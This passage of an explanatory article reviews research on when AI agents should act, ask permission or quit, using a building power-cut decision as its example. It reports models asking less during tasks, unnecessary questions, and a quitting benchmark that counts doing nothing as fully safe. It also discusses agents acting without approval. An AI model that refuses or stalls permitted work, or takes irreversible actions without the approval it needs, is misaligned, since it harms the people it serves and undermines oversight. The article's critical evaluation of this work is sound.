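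When the models judged a proposed action, they could choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and the option of asking the user. Every model asked less often in the tasks than in its judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in 4.2% of the tasks, and the rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

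The comparison does not show the cause, because several things changed at once. In the tasks, the models had to work out the action themselves, and nobody mentioned permission. Building owners still have good reason not to rely on a questionnaire, since a model that recommends calling the caretaker in a written test might cut the power without calling anyone.

How a question was asked also affected the models' answers when they only judged. Across five equivalent versions of the same question, how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

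The models did much better with explicit rules. Three of them applied written policies with an average accuracy of at least 97.3% in cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. Their only errors were six unnecessary questions. They also decided correctly at all 17 points that Pochampally adapted from a retail customer service test. This suggests that the lower rate of asking comes more from unclear instructions than from an inability to follow them, although the rule tests were simple and covered only three models.

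Three computer-science students supplied the human judgements for the main test. They often disagreed, so their labels are weak evidence of when an agent ought to ask. The drop in asking does not depend on their labels, because it is measured by comparing each model with itself.

When a model asked for permission and got a plain "yes", it acted in 117 of 120 cases. When it asked about timing, the same reply led it to act only a third of the time. A caretaker's "yes" is ambiguous if the system asked, "Should I cut the power now, or wait until the residents have been warned?"

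### Tests that treat stopping as safe

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models the option to quit a task in 144 simulated scenarios where a user's harmless request leaves out something important. In one, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

Mentioning that the agent could quit had little effect. An instruction that it must quit if it could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3. The average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03.

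| Model | Safety score without the option | With the firm instruction | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

The safety score counts harm from the agent's actions but not harm from holding back, so an agent that does nothing gets the full 3 out of 3. That is reasonable for a Bitcoin transfer that can wait, but in the building, a system that left the power on before a fire would also get full marks. The instruction has a similar flaw, because cutting the power and leaving it on can both cause harm. A model that obeyed it strictly would quit and leave the power on, however high the risk of fire.

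Another limitation is that one of the 12 models tested, Qwen3-32B, also simulated the tools and gave the scores. Developers have since released newer versions of most of the others.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) has a design that would better suit a test of power cuts. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments and scores agents mainly on how often they get both tasks in a pair right, so an agent that always holds back would score badly. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to hold back appears only after the agent has started using its tools. The same could happen to a power-cut system if it queried the medical register halfway through and got no response.

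*AgentAbstain* also separates tools that look up or check information from tools that commit the agent to an action. Searching a register would be a lookup, and opening the main switch would be a commitment. The tested models include six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. One of these, GPT-5.4, also judges the agents' written answers, but a fixed check of the logs determines whether an agent took a critical action.

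None of these studies alone shows that language models are generally too cautious or too bold. Astra often asked when it could have acted, most of the open models were reluctant to approve a useful tool, and the agents in the quitting study continued until a firm instruction stopped them. The tasks differ in whether a user has already requested the action and whether the model can ask. A designer therefore can't correct for bias by raising or lowering the power-cut threshold by a standard amount.

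### Language models in building control

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to March 2026 on language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, 2026). They rated none of the systems as ready for use, three as close to ready and 63 as suitable only for research.

Four studies in the review included a short trial in a real building, but no study reported sustained use. None therefore documents a language model routinely commanding safety-critical equipment without human approval, which the review treats as a separate category. The review leaves out company products and unreviewed papers, so it may miss some systems already in use.

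Of the 15 studies on control, 12 tested their systems only in simulation. The best evidence from a real building comes from two papers that report energy savings of 47.9% in an office where a language model adjusted the air conditioning for about seven and a half weeks. People stayed involved, and a wrong setting would have made someone uncomfortable, which is far less serious than a wrong power cut that could stop a ventilator.

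Good results on one type of equipment may also not carry over to another. In one study in the review, training GPT-3.5 to diagnose faults in air-handling units raised its accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but the model needed retraining for chillers and for another type of ventilation equipment. A model that recognises faults in one building's wiring may need new tests before anyone relies on it in another building.

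Neubauer and colleagues see more promise in using language models to read manuals, tidy up equipment names and advise operators. They point out that specialised programs forecast energy demand from numerical data better and at lower cost. The same may be true of estimating fire risk from electrical readings, but a language model could still help by reading inspection reports and residents' messages.

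### Letting the model estimate and a rule decide

A designer can use a model's estimate without letting the model make the decision. The model, or a specialised forecaster, supplies the probability of fire, and a few lines of ordinary code compare it with the threshold. This division suits what Yamin and colleagues found in triage, where models ranked the cases well but weighted the two errors inconsistently.

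The gain could be large. In the invented example at a 10% risk, a system that knows the occupancy and applies the threshold correctly has an average net benefit of 0.0153 equivalent fatalities. If a model with the same knowledge made the wrong choice a quarter of the time, the benefit would fall to 0.0089. At an error rate of 40%, it would do no better than cutting the power every time.

The owners can also read a separate rule, dispute the losses it assumes and check afterwards that the system followed it. The model never needs to see those losses, so they can't distort its estimate as they did in the training study by Yamin and colleagues.

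The rule still depends on the estimate, and most of the models in the triage study gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases with known answers. If only one in ten alarms that a model rates at 30% is followed by a fire, the owners could treat 30% as 10%. This works as long as the model ranks risks correctly and the relationship between its ratings and actual fires stays stable. But it requires data on far more fires than most owners will ever see. A company with 10 electrical fires a year across 10,000 buildings would need more than six years to collect as many fires as the main triage comparison had emergencies.

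The main objection to a fixed rule is that it misses facts its designers did not foresee. Pochampally, for example, wrote a three-line rule that decided whether to act by looking for certain words, such as terms that suggest risk. It agreed with the human judgements in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. He also tested 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. The rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs (19%), while the models responded to the difference in between 46% and 71% of pairs.

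A power-cut rule could fail the same way. Suppose the register lists one person in a building who depends on electricity, but a clinic has since moved in four more such patients and told the caretaker by email. The rule would still cut the power at a 10% risk, although five people now depend on it. A language model that read the email might leave the power on.

Whether the model should make the decision therefore depends on how often such surprises happen and how often the model errs. If it always spots the change but makes the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases, it does better than the rule only when more than about 16% of alarms involve such a surprise. If it errs in only 5% of cases, that threshold is about 3%.

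A better arrangement is to let the model correct the number of dependent people after reading the email, then apply the rule to the new number without changing the threshold. The model can misread the email, so the system should record the email as the source of the correction and show it to the caretaker if there is time.

The model should refer the decision to a person when it finds something the rule's inputs don't cover, such as firefighters using the lift or a suspect circuit that feeds the sprinkler pump. Every model in *DelegationBench* asked less often when it was carrying out a task, so ordinary code should also send the question to a person whenever a necessary input is unknown, whether or not the model asks.
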